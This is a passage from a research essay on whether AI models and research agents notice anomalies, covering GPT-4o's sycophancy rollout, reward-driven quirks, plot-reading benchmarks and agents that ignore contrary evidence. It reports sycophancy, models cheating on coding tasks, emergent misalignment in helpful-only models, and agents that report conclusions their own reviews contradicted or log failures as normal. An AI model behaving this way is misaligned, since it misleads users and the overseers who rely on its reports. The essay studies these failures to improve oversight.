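The result depends on how often a fault would set off the alert again. An intruder who still has access, or a network rule that nobody has corrected, can do so repeatedly. If a fault would bring the alert back with probability 0.6, three recurrences raise the probability that the agent is responsible only to about 0.15. Fixing the suspected fault and then waiting therefore helps, because if the alert returns after a proper repair, that fault is a much less likely explanation. Comparing timestamps with training records also helps, because a persistent fault is no more likely to set off the alert when the agent is running code than at other times.

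Testers can also be misled when a surprising answer doesn't recur. If a model gives a hostile answer to a question 5 percent of the time, a tester who repeats the question once has a 95 percent chance of getting a normal answer, and might dismiss the hostile one as a fluke. The tester would have to repeat the question 59 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing another hostile answer.

### An update that felt slightly off

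In April 2025, people at OpenAI noticed something odd about an update to GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks it ran before the release. The new version went through automated tests of skill and behaviour, safety tests, and a trial with a small share of users. Experienced staff also spent time talking to it, in what the company informally calls vibe checks.

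OpenAI's automated tests of a new version of GPT-4o generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the company's release process had no test for it. OpenAI decided to rely on the test and trial results over the expert testers' impressions.

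OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April and monitored early use and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. Staff changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time, so two days of ordinary use produced far more evidence than a trial could.

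OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The user trial was poor evidence for the same reason. People often like being agreed with, so the trial would probably have gone well whether or not the model had become sycophantic. Yet OpenAI gave the trial more weight than the only signal that pointed to the problem.

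Hindsight can make OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers look worse than it was. The testers' impression was vague, and their miss rate and false alarm rate are unknown. If they feel something is slightly off with most updates, including ones that turn out fine, the company had a reasonable case for overruling them. To find out, it would have to record the testers' impressions before every release and compare them with what happened afterwards. OpenAI promised to give such impressions more weight and to block releases because of them, even when the measured results look good.

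In terms of the five steps, the testers had looked at the behaviour and seen it as odd, and nobody blamed it on a faulty instrument. But they never turned their impression into a testable claim, such as "this version agrees with false statements more often than the last one", so it was easy to override when the numbers were good.

### The goblins

Companies found several incidents in 2026 by searching stored test transcripts, but users and staff still spotted some odd behaviour first. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often.

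After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked the team to include it in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The team decided this wasn't especially alarming, which seems reasonable for rare words in harmless metaphors.

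With GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed a larger increase, and this time OpenAI looked for the cause. ChatGPT's optional Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of all answers but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy answer therefore had nearly 80 times as many mentions as an answer without that personality. The team then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the data sets. The mentions had then spread to answers without that personality, probably in part because the company reused some of the model's outputs as training data.

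People noticed the goblins without any fall in test scores or jump in training curves to alert them. An AI agent then helped to trace the cause once people had told it what to look for. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time the team found the cause, so employees who tried it in Codex saw the goblins at once. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. Outsiders found that instruction before OpenAI published its account on 29 April 2026. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes a post about it from the day before.

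If the model had picked up a subtler habit, such as slightly favouring one kind of advice, the same reward could have spread it just as well. Users would have found it much harder to notice, because no single answer would have looked strange and there would have been no odd word to count.

### Misalignment in models already in use

People can know that a kind of behaviour exists and still not check for it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Evans describes models that Anthropic had trained to be "helpful-only", meaning they answer every request, even harmful ones. AI companies use such models internally to measure how dangerous a model could be without its safeguards. Researchers who studied Anthropic's versions found that they had some malicious tendencies of their own. The company hadn't intended this, and according to Evans, the people using the models to develop the next generation hadn't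 realised it.

By then emergent misalignment was well known, and Anthropic researchers had reproduced it in a more realistic setting, with a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. The earlier experiments may even have been falsely reassuring. Betley's team had concluded that the jailbroken models it used for comparison, which are much like a helpful-only model, didn't become broadly misaligned. On the questions fixed in advance, however, the commenter's figures put the jailbroken model at 5.2 percent, almost level with the model trained on insecure code. If those figures are right, the published results already contained a hint that training a model to comply with everything could affect its other behaviour.

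## Whether AI models see what they do not expect

In most of these cases a person noticed the odd behaviour. When an agent runs the research, it will often be the first reader of a result and sometimes the only one. Most of the direct evidence on whether models notice oddities in their own results comes from tests that use plots. A tester can secretly alter the data, have the model plot them, and compare the model's description with what the plot shows.

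### Two models and the gorilla

*Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025) describes an early trial in which a user gave ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the step counts and BMI figures that Yanai and Lercher had arranged to form a gorilla when plotted. The models got the open instructions, with no hypotheses to test. Both plotted steps against BMI, which most of the students who missed the gorilla presumably never did, but neither mentioned anything strange. ChatGPT reported no strong correlation, and Claude reported weak negative correlations of −0.31 for men and −0.23 for women.

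ChatGPT and Claude both did better when the user uploaded the scatterplot as an image and asked about it. ChatGPT said the points had unintentionally formed an artistic pattern, and offered to redraw the plot with trend lines or with small random shifts to the points, which could have blurred the anomaly. Claude described bands and curves that real measurements wouldn't produce, and warned against relying on its earlier correlations. Claude never recognised the gorilla in the plot, but an analyst mainly needs to know that the data are artificial.

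This was one conversation with each of two models that are now long out of date, but it suggested that a model could plot data and then describe it without properly looking at the plot.

### Reversed cars and diamonds

Posit, a company that makes data-analysis software, built a more systematic test called bluffbench. For the test, described in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, Couch and Altman (2025) secretly altered well-known data sets. One was mtcars, a table of car models that comes with the programming language R. They replaced each car's horsepower with the highest value in the table minus the car's own, so the most powerful car ended up with zero. The plot then showed fuel efficiency rising with horsepower, when in reality it falls.

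They made 11 such samples and gave each one three times to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models wrote the code for the plot, saw the result and described it. In the answers that Couch and Altman quote, all three reported that efficiency falls as horsepower rises, which is true of real cars but not of the plot. Overall, at most about one answer in ten was right.

Few analysts will encounter a secretly altered textbook data set, so the team also invented 13 more realistic ones, whose names only suggested a trend. One listed weekly study hours and exam scores for 75 students. Scores were essentially unrelated to study hours, except that students who studied for 20 to 25 hours did far better than everyone else. The three models scored between 50 and 65 percent on data of this kind (Couch and Altman, 2026, *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots*).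 Some answers mixed what the data showed with what the model expected. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, pointed out the cluster of high scores but still said that more study went with slightly better results on average.

The models could read plots when they had no expectation about them. Altman and Couch (2026) checked this in *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere* by giving them data with neutral names, such as a table called "df" with columns "x" and "y", and simple patterns, such as a rising line or a curve. GPT-5.2 described 100 percent of these plots correctly, Claude Opus 4.5 92 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85 percent. Yet none of the three ever correctly reported that larger diamonds were cheaper in an altered table of diamond prices.

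A tighter control would have used the altered plots with their labels removed as the neutral plots. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Altman and Couch cite 2025 work by Vo and colleagues, in which models correctly counted the legs of a dog in a picture when it had four, but failed when it had five. The models' answers also resemble those of the students who called a red six of spades an ordinary six of hearts.

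### A correct description that the model ignored

Altman and Couch then tried to fix the problem. In one attempt, the model first had to write itself a memo describing only the visible shapes, as if it knew nothing about the subject. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 also got up to 2,000 tokens for reasoning before it answered. Neither improved the scores on the altered familiar data, but the memo raised accuracy on the more realistic data to 92 percent.

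The most revealing attempt used two copies of the same model. The first saw the plot without the earlier conversation, was told to ignore the axis labels, and wrote a description for the second. These descriptions were fairly accurate, but the second copy typically doubted or ignored them. For the altered diamonds, the first copy correctly reported a falling trend, and the second read this and told the user that the trend was rising.

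The team even started the main copy's answer with the correct description and had the model continue from there. Scores went up, but mostly because the grader gave credit for the inserted text. The model still largely kept to its own interpretation.

The copy that ignored the labels could see the pattern but couldn't know it was odd, because a falling line is only surprising to someone who knows that the axes are size and price. The main copy knew the axes but didn't accept the pattern. Kuhn argued that expectations both hide anomalies and make them detectable, and this design separated the two effects without benefiting from either. Altman and Couch don't just tell models to ignore the labels, since a useful agent has to know what to expect and still accept what the plot shows when it differs.

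Adding a second reader to check an agent's work may not correct the agent's errors. In this case the checker was right and the agent received its report, but the agent did not change its conclusion. An overseer who read only the final answer would not have known that they disagreed.

### From 9 to 73 percent

The models released over the next few months did much better without any special repair. Couch and Altman give the scores of each model that set a new record on the altered familiar data:

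| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 26B | March 2026 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% |

If the test still consisted of 11 samples with three attempts each, the best score rose from 3 correct answers out of 33 to 24 out of 33. The test is small, and three attempts at the same sample aren't independent, but chance is very unlikely to explain a rise that large.

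Fable 5's score probably understates how well it reads plots. Anthropic screens requests to the model for sensitive topics such as biology and passes flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Couch and Altman, nearly all the samples that Fable 5 failed had triggered the biology filter, so Opus 4.8 had answered them. One of the familiar data sets, iris, is a table of flower measurements, and a filter for dangerous biology may well flag such harmless data.

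Anthropic has said that, on average, fewer than 5 percent of sessions are passed on in this way (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On bluffbench the share must have been several times higher, because wrong answers alone made up 27 percent of the total. The filters distort other tests too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a set of graduate-level science questions on which the model's accuracy falls from 93 to 56 percent if refusals count as failures. The 73 percent is still the right figure for what a user of Fable 5 would have got.

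Couch and Altman also point out that the test and their articles about it were public, so newer models might have learned about them in training or recognised that they were being tested. A later experiment makes it less likely that this explains the whole rise. Posit put the same kind of trick into longer, messier sessions and expected models to fall for it again, but they mostly didn't.

The team then reversed the trick by asking the model to alter the data and secretly changing the plot to show the original relationship. The model had a very strong reason to expect a particular picture, because it had just made a change with an obvious effect. Models reliably pointed out that the plot looked as if the data had not changed. Memorised answers to the old test would have been of little use.

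### Subtle flaws in a realistic session

Posit released a harder test, bluffbench2, in July 2026. The model works as an agent that can run R code in a user's session. The user first makes a few routine requests, such as loading a file and making a table or a plot, and the model also receives the automatic reminders and other clutter that coding agents normally get. Then the user asks for a plot that shows a realistic flaw in the data, such as a sensor stuck on one value, two swapped columns, or some rows in different units.

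In Posit's main example, a table of patient data includes cholesterol values that one study site never measured. Somebody filled the gaps with estimates from a formula, so a few points in an otherwise ordinary scatter plot lie exactly on a straight line. An analyst who notices the line can trace the points to the site and remove the estimates instead of mistaking them for measurements.

A model gets a full point if its next response mentions the flaw. If it doesn't, the user asks something like "what do you see in the plot?", and the model gets half a point for mentioning the flaw then. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 16 percent.

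The scores imply that these two models caught between 16 and 32 percent of the flaws. The figure is 16 percent if every point came from an unprompted remark, and 32 percent if they caught every flaw only after the extra question, for half a point each. They failed to mention at least 68 percent of the flaws, even when the user asked what they saw.

Posit thinks the models fail to mention subtle flaws in plots mainly because their vision isn't good enough. In an earlier version of the cholesterol plot, the points on the line were slightly denser, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently noticed them. More generally, models tended to mention flaws reliably once the team made them a bit more obvious. Posit therefore rejects the alternative explanation that the models see the subtle flaws but don't mention them.

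That conclusion is plausible, but the improvement with more marked flaws doesn't settle it. Both explanations predict that improvement, because a bolder flaw is easier to see and also harder to leave out of a description. The follow-up question is better evidence, because a model that had seen the flaw but left it out to keep the conversation moving would presumably mention it when asked, and the models mostly didn't. Posit acknowledges that behaviour plays some part, since it also describes the test as drawing out a tendency to act as though the analysis were going smoothly.

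In January, Altman and Couch had concluded that the models' trouble was not a problem of vision. The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different kinds of anomaly. A reversed trend fills the whole plot, and a model that could describe the same shape under neutral labels was able to see it. A few points on a line are a small detail in a crowded plot. By July, the leading models had largely stopped letting their expectations override what they saw, so the anomalies they still missed were mostly details they couldn't see.

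The score also counts only hits, so a model that flagged a problem in every plot could do well. To use a model as a monitor, an overseer would need to know its false alarm rate on clean data too.

### Lines that cover the data

Without being asked, some of the models sometimes added a fitted line, which shows the average trend, and a shaded band, which shows the line's uncertainty. According to Posit, this seemed to make them substantially less likely to notice the flaw.

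The models chose when to add the lines; Posit didn't assign them at random. The models may have added them more often on plots where the flaw was harder to see anyway. But a line could also make a flaw harder to notice. In the cholesterol example, the invented values lie where a formula predicted them, so a fitted line would probably run close to the points that should look suspicious. A line also gives the model something easy to describe.

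An agent that reads plots poorly can partly compensate with code. A stuck sensor produces a long run of identical values, which a one-line check would find even if the run is hard to see in a plot. The agents in bluffbench2 could run such checks in R. However, someone has to think of a stuck sensor before writing a check for one, while a plot can reveal a flaw that nobody has thought of.

The scores from July probably don't describe the best models of December 2026. The leading models have changed since July, and Posit doesn't seem to have published newer scores. The best score on the first bluffbench doubled between December 2025 and May 2026, and a similar rise could have happened here.

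### Right once and right every time

More recently, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy. One prompt shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly in each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

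The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of the prompts right on a single try, but passed only 85.8 percent of the families on average. Some strong models did worse. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7 percent, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

If a model's errors were independent and it was right 97 percent of the time, it would pass only

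0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61

of the families. The leading models did much better than that, so their errors must cluster in particular families. An overseer who has the same model read a plot twice will therefore catch fewer errors than independence would suggest. The second reading isn't worthless, though, because with several attempts the top five could solve every family.

Visual errors made up 73 percent of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 31 percent of wrong answers involved a position, direction or path in an image, and 23 percent involved counting objects. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text and symbols. This fits Posit's view that visual perception is now a large part of the problem, and it suggests that longer thinking won't easily fix it.

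But every prompt in the exam asks about something specific. A model that counts the mugs correctly has shown that it can see them, but it might still not mention that one is floating in the air. The exam measures how reliably a model can see what it is asked about. To notice an anomaly, a model must also pick it out without being asked, so if anything the exam's scores overstate how often a model would notice one.

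### Comparing models with people

Couch and Altman write that any human data scientist would probably score near 100 percent on the first bluffbench. Posit also says that models lag behind human analysts on bluffbench2, where it expects an attentive analyst to excel. Posit describes no test in which people did the same tasks, so both human scores are assumptions.

The assumption is reasonable for the first bluffbench, because a reversed trend is hard to miss when someone has been asked to describe the plot. It is much less safe for bluffbench2. An analyst who is halfway through a long session and wants the plot for some other purpose might overlook a few points on a line, just as people with another task missed the dinosaur in the scatterplots. The models' score of 16 percent is poor, but nobody knows how far below the human score it is.

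Posit also has a commercial interest in the question. It sells tools for data analysis, and its agent, Posit Assistant, works in short steps so that a person can check each one. Evidence that independent agents miss things supports that design. Couch and Altman also report that most of the models they tried did better on bluffbench inside Posit Assistant than with a minimal set-up, and the software that assembles Posit Assistant's prompts isn't public. But they published the first test for others to run, and they announced that models had nearly mastered it, which did little for the company's commercial interest.

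People did take part in two other tests, and there the gap mostly disappears or reverses. For Humanity's First Exam, four raters answered the first question of each family, and according to Faisal they were right 90.8 percent of the time on a single attempt. Each of those questions stayed in the exam only if at least three raters got it right, so an average of 90.8 percent means that exactly one rater was wrong on about 37 percent of them. The best models scored higher, at 96 to 98 percent, even though the exam's designers had picked questions that at least one earlier model had failed. The human figure covers single attempts, so it can't show whether people would beat the models at answering correctly 16 times in a row.

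*FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial vision, includes questions about scenes in which something moves. GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category on real scenes, but people were more accurate than all the unmodified models on simulated scenes. People and models answered different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough.

People, too, can give the answer that fits an earlier picture. On *FlowBench*, they answered 84 percent of questions correctly when the motion left the answer unchanged, but only 68.5 percent when it changed the answer. When the motion changed which object was nearer, they scored 54 percent, and every wrong answer had been right before the motion.

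The models' failures differ from the human ones in important ways, however. The students in the playing-card experiment only glimpsed each card, whereas the models in the first bluffbench had the whole plot available while they wrote and still described a different one. A longer look usually helped the students, but extra reasoning did not help Claude Opus 4.5 on the altered familiar data. The radiologists saw the gorilla once someone pointed it out, but models mostly failed to mention the flaws in bluffbench2 even after a second question. That question was much vaguer than pointing out the gorilla, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

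A warning can help a model, much as a first altered card helped the students. Altman and Couch say that a model is more likely to read the diamonds plot correctly if the user mentions having modified the data. In research, though, someone would already have to know about the anomaly to give such a warning.

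## Whether AI research agents act on contrary evidence

An agent can receive a correct description of an odd result and still continue as before, as one copy of a model did in the plot-reading experiments. An agent has many more chances to do this in a research project, where it can run further experiments, write a report and review that report without revising its conclusions. Measurements of this behavior depend heavily on what researchers count as acting on evidence.

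### Results that agents collect and don't use

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly required the agent to follow a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. Others required it to work out something hidden, such as which metal ions a solution contained. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

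To study the reasoning, the team took a sample of the transcripts, apparently 626, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgment about evidence, or a commitment to an answer. The model then linked related steps, for example a piece of evidence and a hypothesis it contradicted. The team searched the resulting diagrams for predefined patterns. Evidence with no link to any later step counted as ignored.

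By this method, agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of transcripts and revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26 percent. In 53 percent they stated a hypothesis that they never tested.

In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule from its spectra. It proposed a structure and simulated its spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. The agent wrote that its proposed structure therefore couldn't be right. Two messages later, it submitted the same structure as its final answer, arguing that simulations are approximate.

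The 68 percent figure is the share of transcripts with at least one unused result, so it depends partly on how many results each transcript contains. Suppose an agent fails to use each result with probability 0.1, independently. A transcript with 4 results then has about a 34 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of containing an unused one, and a transcript with 16 results has an 81 percent chance. The measured rates were 35 percent for GPT-OSS and 81 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also tended to make more tool calls. The better model may look more careless simply because it collected more evidence.

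The labelling rules probably raise the figure too. They counted every tool output as evidence, so a message confirming that a file had been saved could count as ignored evidence. This may be why the rate was highest in the procedural tasks (82 percent) and lowest in the tasks that depended most on weighing evidence (60 percent). The labelling model was also instructed to leave out any link it was unsure of, and a missing link makes evidence look unused. Three experts checked the labels on 25 transcripts and agreed with 95.7 percent of them. But they were mostly judging labels the model had already supplied, which is a weaker test of whether it had left any out.

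The 26 percent figure has a different problem, which is that an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise, so the rate shouldn't be close to 100 percent. A fairer comparison uses only cases in which the evidence contradicted the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a belief in 41 percent of its transcripts and left a contradiction unrepaired in 23 percent. For GPT-4o the figures were 21 and 24 percent, and for GPT-OSS 13 and 8 percent. Some transcripts may contain both patterns, so these numbers don't give an exact success rate, but they suggest that agents responded to contradictions roughly as often as they left them unrepaired, or somewhat more often.

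These figures come from a table in the paper's appendix, but they conflict with the appendix's text, which gives revision rates of 4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1 percent for GPT-4o. The table's three revision rates average 25 percent, which is much closer to the headline figure.

### How much the surrounding software matters

Ríos-García and colleagues also conclude that better scaffolds can't fix these habits. In their statistical model, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation and the scaffold for only 1.5 percent. However, that analysis measured whether agents completed their tasks, not how they treated evidence. The team labelled reasoning steps from only one of its two scaffolds, so it couldn't compare how agents handled evidence under each. Both scaffolds were simple, and neither had a separate agent checking the work. The result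 is good evidence that switching between two basic scaffolds makes little difference to task completion, but weak evidence about more elaborate scaffolds.

In another experiment, the team started some agents partway through an earlier attempt, with the earlier steps already in their history. On two of the tasks that required working out something hidden, agents that inherited nearly all of a failed attempt succeeded at most 12 percent of the time. They could still have run more tests, but they seldom recovered from the wrong argument they had inherited.

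### False results in a simulated project

Counting patterns in transcripts can't show whether an agent should have doubted a particular result. In *InquiTree*, Cui (2026) therefore planted results known to be false in simulated projects built from 30 neuroscience papers. The agent proposes a subtopic and then a study, and the software returns the closest match from the paper, along with its result. With a probability adjustable in steps of 10 percent, the software instead returns a plausible false result that contradicts the paper.

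After each result, the agent could repeat the study, explore a new subtopic or draw a conclusion. Its instructions were to repeat a study if the outcome looked unreliable or differed from what the agent expected. Cui counted a false result as caught if the agent repeated the study immediately.

For comparison, Cui showed the models the false results on their own and asked whether each was scientifically valid. Many models were right about half the time. Within the projects, they sometimes caught a smaller share of the false results. Cui concludes that long projects weaken critical judgment because agents focused on keeping their account coherent pay less attention to whether the results are right.

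The comparison supports that conclusion less than it seems to. A model that guesses at random whether a result is valid will catch half of the false results but also reject half of the true ones. In the projects, agents repeated studies with true results far less often than studies with false ones, and Cui describes their tendency to raise false alarms as near zero.

Suppose an agent sees 100 false results and 100 true ones, and repeats 30 of the studies that gave false results and 2 of those that gave true ones. Its hit rate is 30 percent, but 30 of its 32 repeats, or 94 percent, are justified. An agent that decided by tossing a coin would have a hit rate of 50 percent, but only half of its repeats would be justified. The first agent is better at telling true results from false ones, even though it catches fewer of the false ones. It needs more evidence before it repeats a study, much as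 people do before they report a target when targets are rare.

It's also possible that Cui is right. His control used only false results, so nobody knows how often the models would have rejected true results shown in isolation. If they would have rejected just 2 in 100, they did judge results better when they saw them in isolation. To settle this, he would need to show the models true results in isolation as well.

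The measure counts some sensible responses as misses, such as doubting a result and deciding to check it with a different study. The false results had to be subtle enough to deceive, so an agent has little except its knowledge of neuroscience to help it spot them. Accepting a plausible result may be reasonable when the project has a limited number of turns. But a false result that an agent never questions can end up in its conclusions, and a high threshold for questioning results is a poor policy if such errors are serious.

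The models Cui tested, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all date from 2025, so they are of roughly the same generation as those in the transcript study.

### Newer models

Newer agents sometimes find a serious flaw in their own work but don't revise their conclusions. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 research tasks based on published papers. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each agent planned a study, ran it, wrote a report and reviewed that report. In 660 of the 800 runs, or 82.5 percent, the agent identified a critical problem during its review but still reported its original conclusion. In 60.8 percent, it left contradictory evidence unaddressed.

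In one run, an agent had to solve six problems and would be scored on its average improvement over a reference method. It was ahead on four of them, but a score of −12.1 on a fifth brought the average down to about −2. In its log, the agent correctly identified the fifth problem as the dominant one. After one failed attempt to fix it, the agent spent its remaining effort on a problem where it was already ahead. Its score on that problem rose from 0.38 to 0.79, which raised the average by only 0.07.

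An AI judge produced these figures from the agents' code, data and logs. In 50 runs that experts also labelled, the experts had found about 85 percent of the failures the judge reported. But Fei and colleagues are less confident in the judge's labels for one group of failures, which includes the unrevised conclusions. Human researchers also publish papers with known weaknesses, and the study didn't have people do the same tasks, so it's hard to tell how unusual 82.5 percent is.

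These agents completed most of the five steps. They recorded the problem, looked at it and recognised it, but didn't follow it up. This is better for an overseer than a missed anomaly, because anyone who reads the review can see the warning.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, used much shorter tasks and got a more mixed result. They had agents answer a question by searching a small collection of made-up documents about fictional people and events. In some trials, the user suggested a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check.

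The wrong suggestion caused no detectable loss of accuracy in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. It lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol by 42 percentage points and of GPT-5.6 Luna by 43.5, mostly because they didn't find the contrary documents. In the 66 trials where Sol opened one after a wrong suggestion, it never gave the suggested answer. MiniMax M2.5, by contrast, appeared to follow the wrong suggestion in 45 percent of the trials where it had opened contrary evidence.

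The search tool may exaggerate the problem for the GPT models. It ranked documents by keywords, so an agent that searched for the suggested name would mostly get documents about that person. But real search tools can have similar effects, and an agent that looks only for evidence supporting one explanation will often find some.

Xiao and Yu also gave agents a history of ten steps along a dead end. Claude Opus 5 switched to a productive line of search 15 percentage points less often after this history than after an equally long history of irrelevant steps. Qwen3-Next switched in 87 percent of trials after the irrelevant steps and in 23.5 percent after the dead end. Whether the earlier work was described as the agent's own or someone else's made no detectable difference. Handing an alignment project to a fresh agent may therefore not help if the agent inherits the notes from earlier sessions.

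Both studies included Claude Sonnet 5. It handled a wrong suggestion well in a short search, but Fei and colleagues found broadly the same failures in all eight systems they tested. One plausible reason is that changing course takes more work in a research project. The agent may have to repeat experiments and rewrite a report that already looks finished, whereas in a short search it only has to give a different name. Neither study included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the newest models may do better.

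### Correct updating with an incomplete list

There is good evidence that reasoning models can weigh evidence correctly when the problem is well defined. *DERELAB* (2026) reports significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, but letting Qwen3-32B think at length before answering nearly removed its bias. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared models with Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability.

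The main test was an invented world with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The model received the starting probability of each class and the probability of each experimental outcome for each class. It then chose experiments, saw the results and stated new probabilities. The models were badly wrong after a few experiments without reasoning, but with reasoning, current open models such as Gemma 4 came very close to the correct probabilities, and their remaining errors were mostly slips in arithmetic. A harder version had no exact formula, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes made up the output of simulations it couldn't run. Once it could run code, it wrote a proper simulation and did about as well as the ideal method.

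These results make it unlikely that agents ignore contrary evidence because they can't do the calculation. But the true class was always one of the eight on the list, and the model had the probability of each result under each class. A researcher who finds an anomaly usually has neither advantage. Bayes' rule only divides probability among the listed explanations, so an explanation that isn't on the list has a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it.

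Suppose an agent trains a model with a new method and its test score jumps. The agent considers two explanations, that the method works or that this was a lucky training run, and gives each a probability of 0.5. It then finds that the model scores just as well when the questions are deleted and only the answer options remain. Say this result has a probability of 0.001 if the method works and 0.0001 if the run was lucky. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the method works is now

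(0.5 × 0.001) / (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.91.

The agent has done the arithmetic perfectly, and a result that should have alarmed it has made it more confident. Now suppose it had set aside a probability of 0.02 for "something else", such as a leak of the answers, and had given the two named explanations 0.49 each. If the odd result has a probability of 0.2 under "something else", the three products are:

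| Explanation | Before | Probability of the result | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method works | 0.49 | 0.001 | 0.00049 | 11% |
| Lucky run | 0.49 | 0.0001 | 0.000049 | 1% |
| Something else | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 88% |

Allowing a small probability for an unknown explanation reverses the conclusion. The 0.2 is the weak point, because nobody can say exactly how likely a result is under an explanation that nobody has thought of. If it were 0.01, the probability of "something else" would be only 27 percent, which would still be a reason to investigate, but a much less urgent one.

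The agent could also have noticed the problem without a third explanation. Its two explanations together gave the result a probability of only 0.00055. Bayes' rule divides by this number to make the new probabilities add up to one, so they don't show how small it was. A low probability alone doesn't prove that something is wrong, since any particular sequence of 20 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million. The agent would have to check whether the result was much less likely than the results its explanations normally produce.

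Filbry and colleagues included one test with an open list, a game of 20 Questions in which the model kept its own list of possible animals and could drop or add some after each answer. The best model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. This is closer to research, but adding an animal to a list is much easier than realising that the answer file has leaked. Fei and colleagues point out that if an agent never considers a second hypothesis, its transcript contains nothing to compare the first one with. A monitor reading that transcript would have to think of the missing explanation by itself.

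### Anomalies that a research system missed

*AGON* (2026), by Sun, Ren and colleagues, gives some examples of missing explanations from its developers' own system, Agon, in which AI agents propose ideas, run experiments, audit each other's work and write papers. In one robotics project, the trained robot never touched its target object in 1,280 attempts, yet every attempt was logged as normal. In other experiments, the agents accepted videos of grippers closing on empty air as valid evidence.

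In another project, the sign of a reward was reversed, so a search program kept exploring the worst options. When asked about the poor performance, the AI system gave a sophisticated explanation of how the search algorithm sometimes finds good moves in bad places, but it never looked at the reward values. An agent could weigh several such explanations perfectly and still miss the error, because none of them involves a reversed sign. In a third case, a success rate went from 0 to 100 percent because the criterion for success had quietly become weaker.

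These cases illustrate the problem without showing how common it is. Sun and colleagues don't report how many anomalies their system caught or how often it made each kind of mistake, and they naturally remember the failures that a person had to fix. They also say that the limits they found are current ones and will change as models improve.

They also report the opposite failure, in which their agents acted on contrary evidence too soon. The agents sometimes abandoned an idea after one negative result, although a first experiment often fails because of a bug.

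## Automated alignment researchers and the scores they work toward

The agents in those studies mostly worked on general scientific problems. Teams that build automated alignment researchers have usually given them a score to raise, and the score affects what the agents look for and what they have reason to report.

### A weak teacher and a stronger student

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues published their experiment with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers chose a problem that simulates how people may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, using feedback that contains mistakes. A weak model represents the people, and a stronger model represents the advanced system.

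The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people had preferred. The weak model, with half a billion parameters, labelled the training examples and got some of them wrong. The strong model, with four billion, learned from those labels. The agents had to find a training method that made the strong model better at the task than the weak one, and they never received the correct labels.

The team measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

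PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

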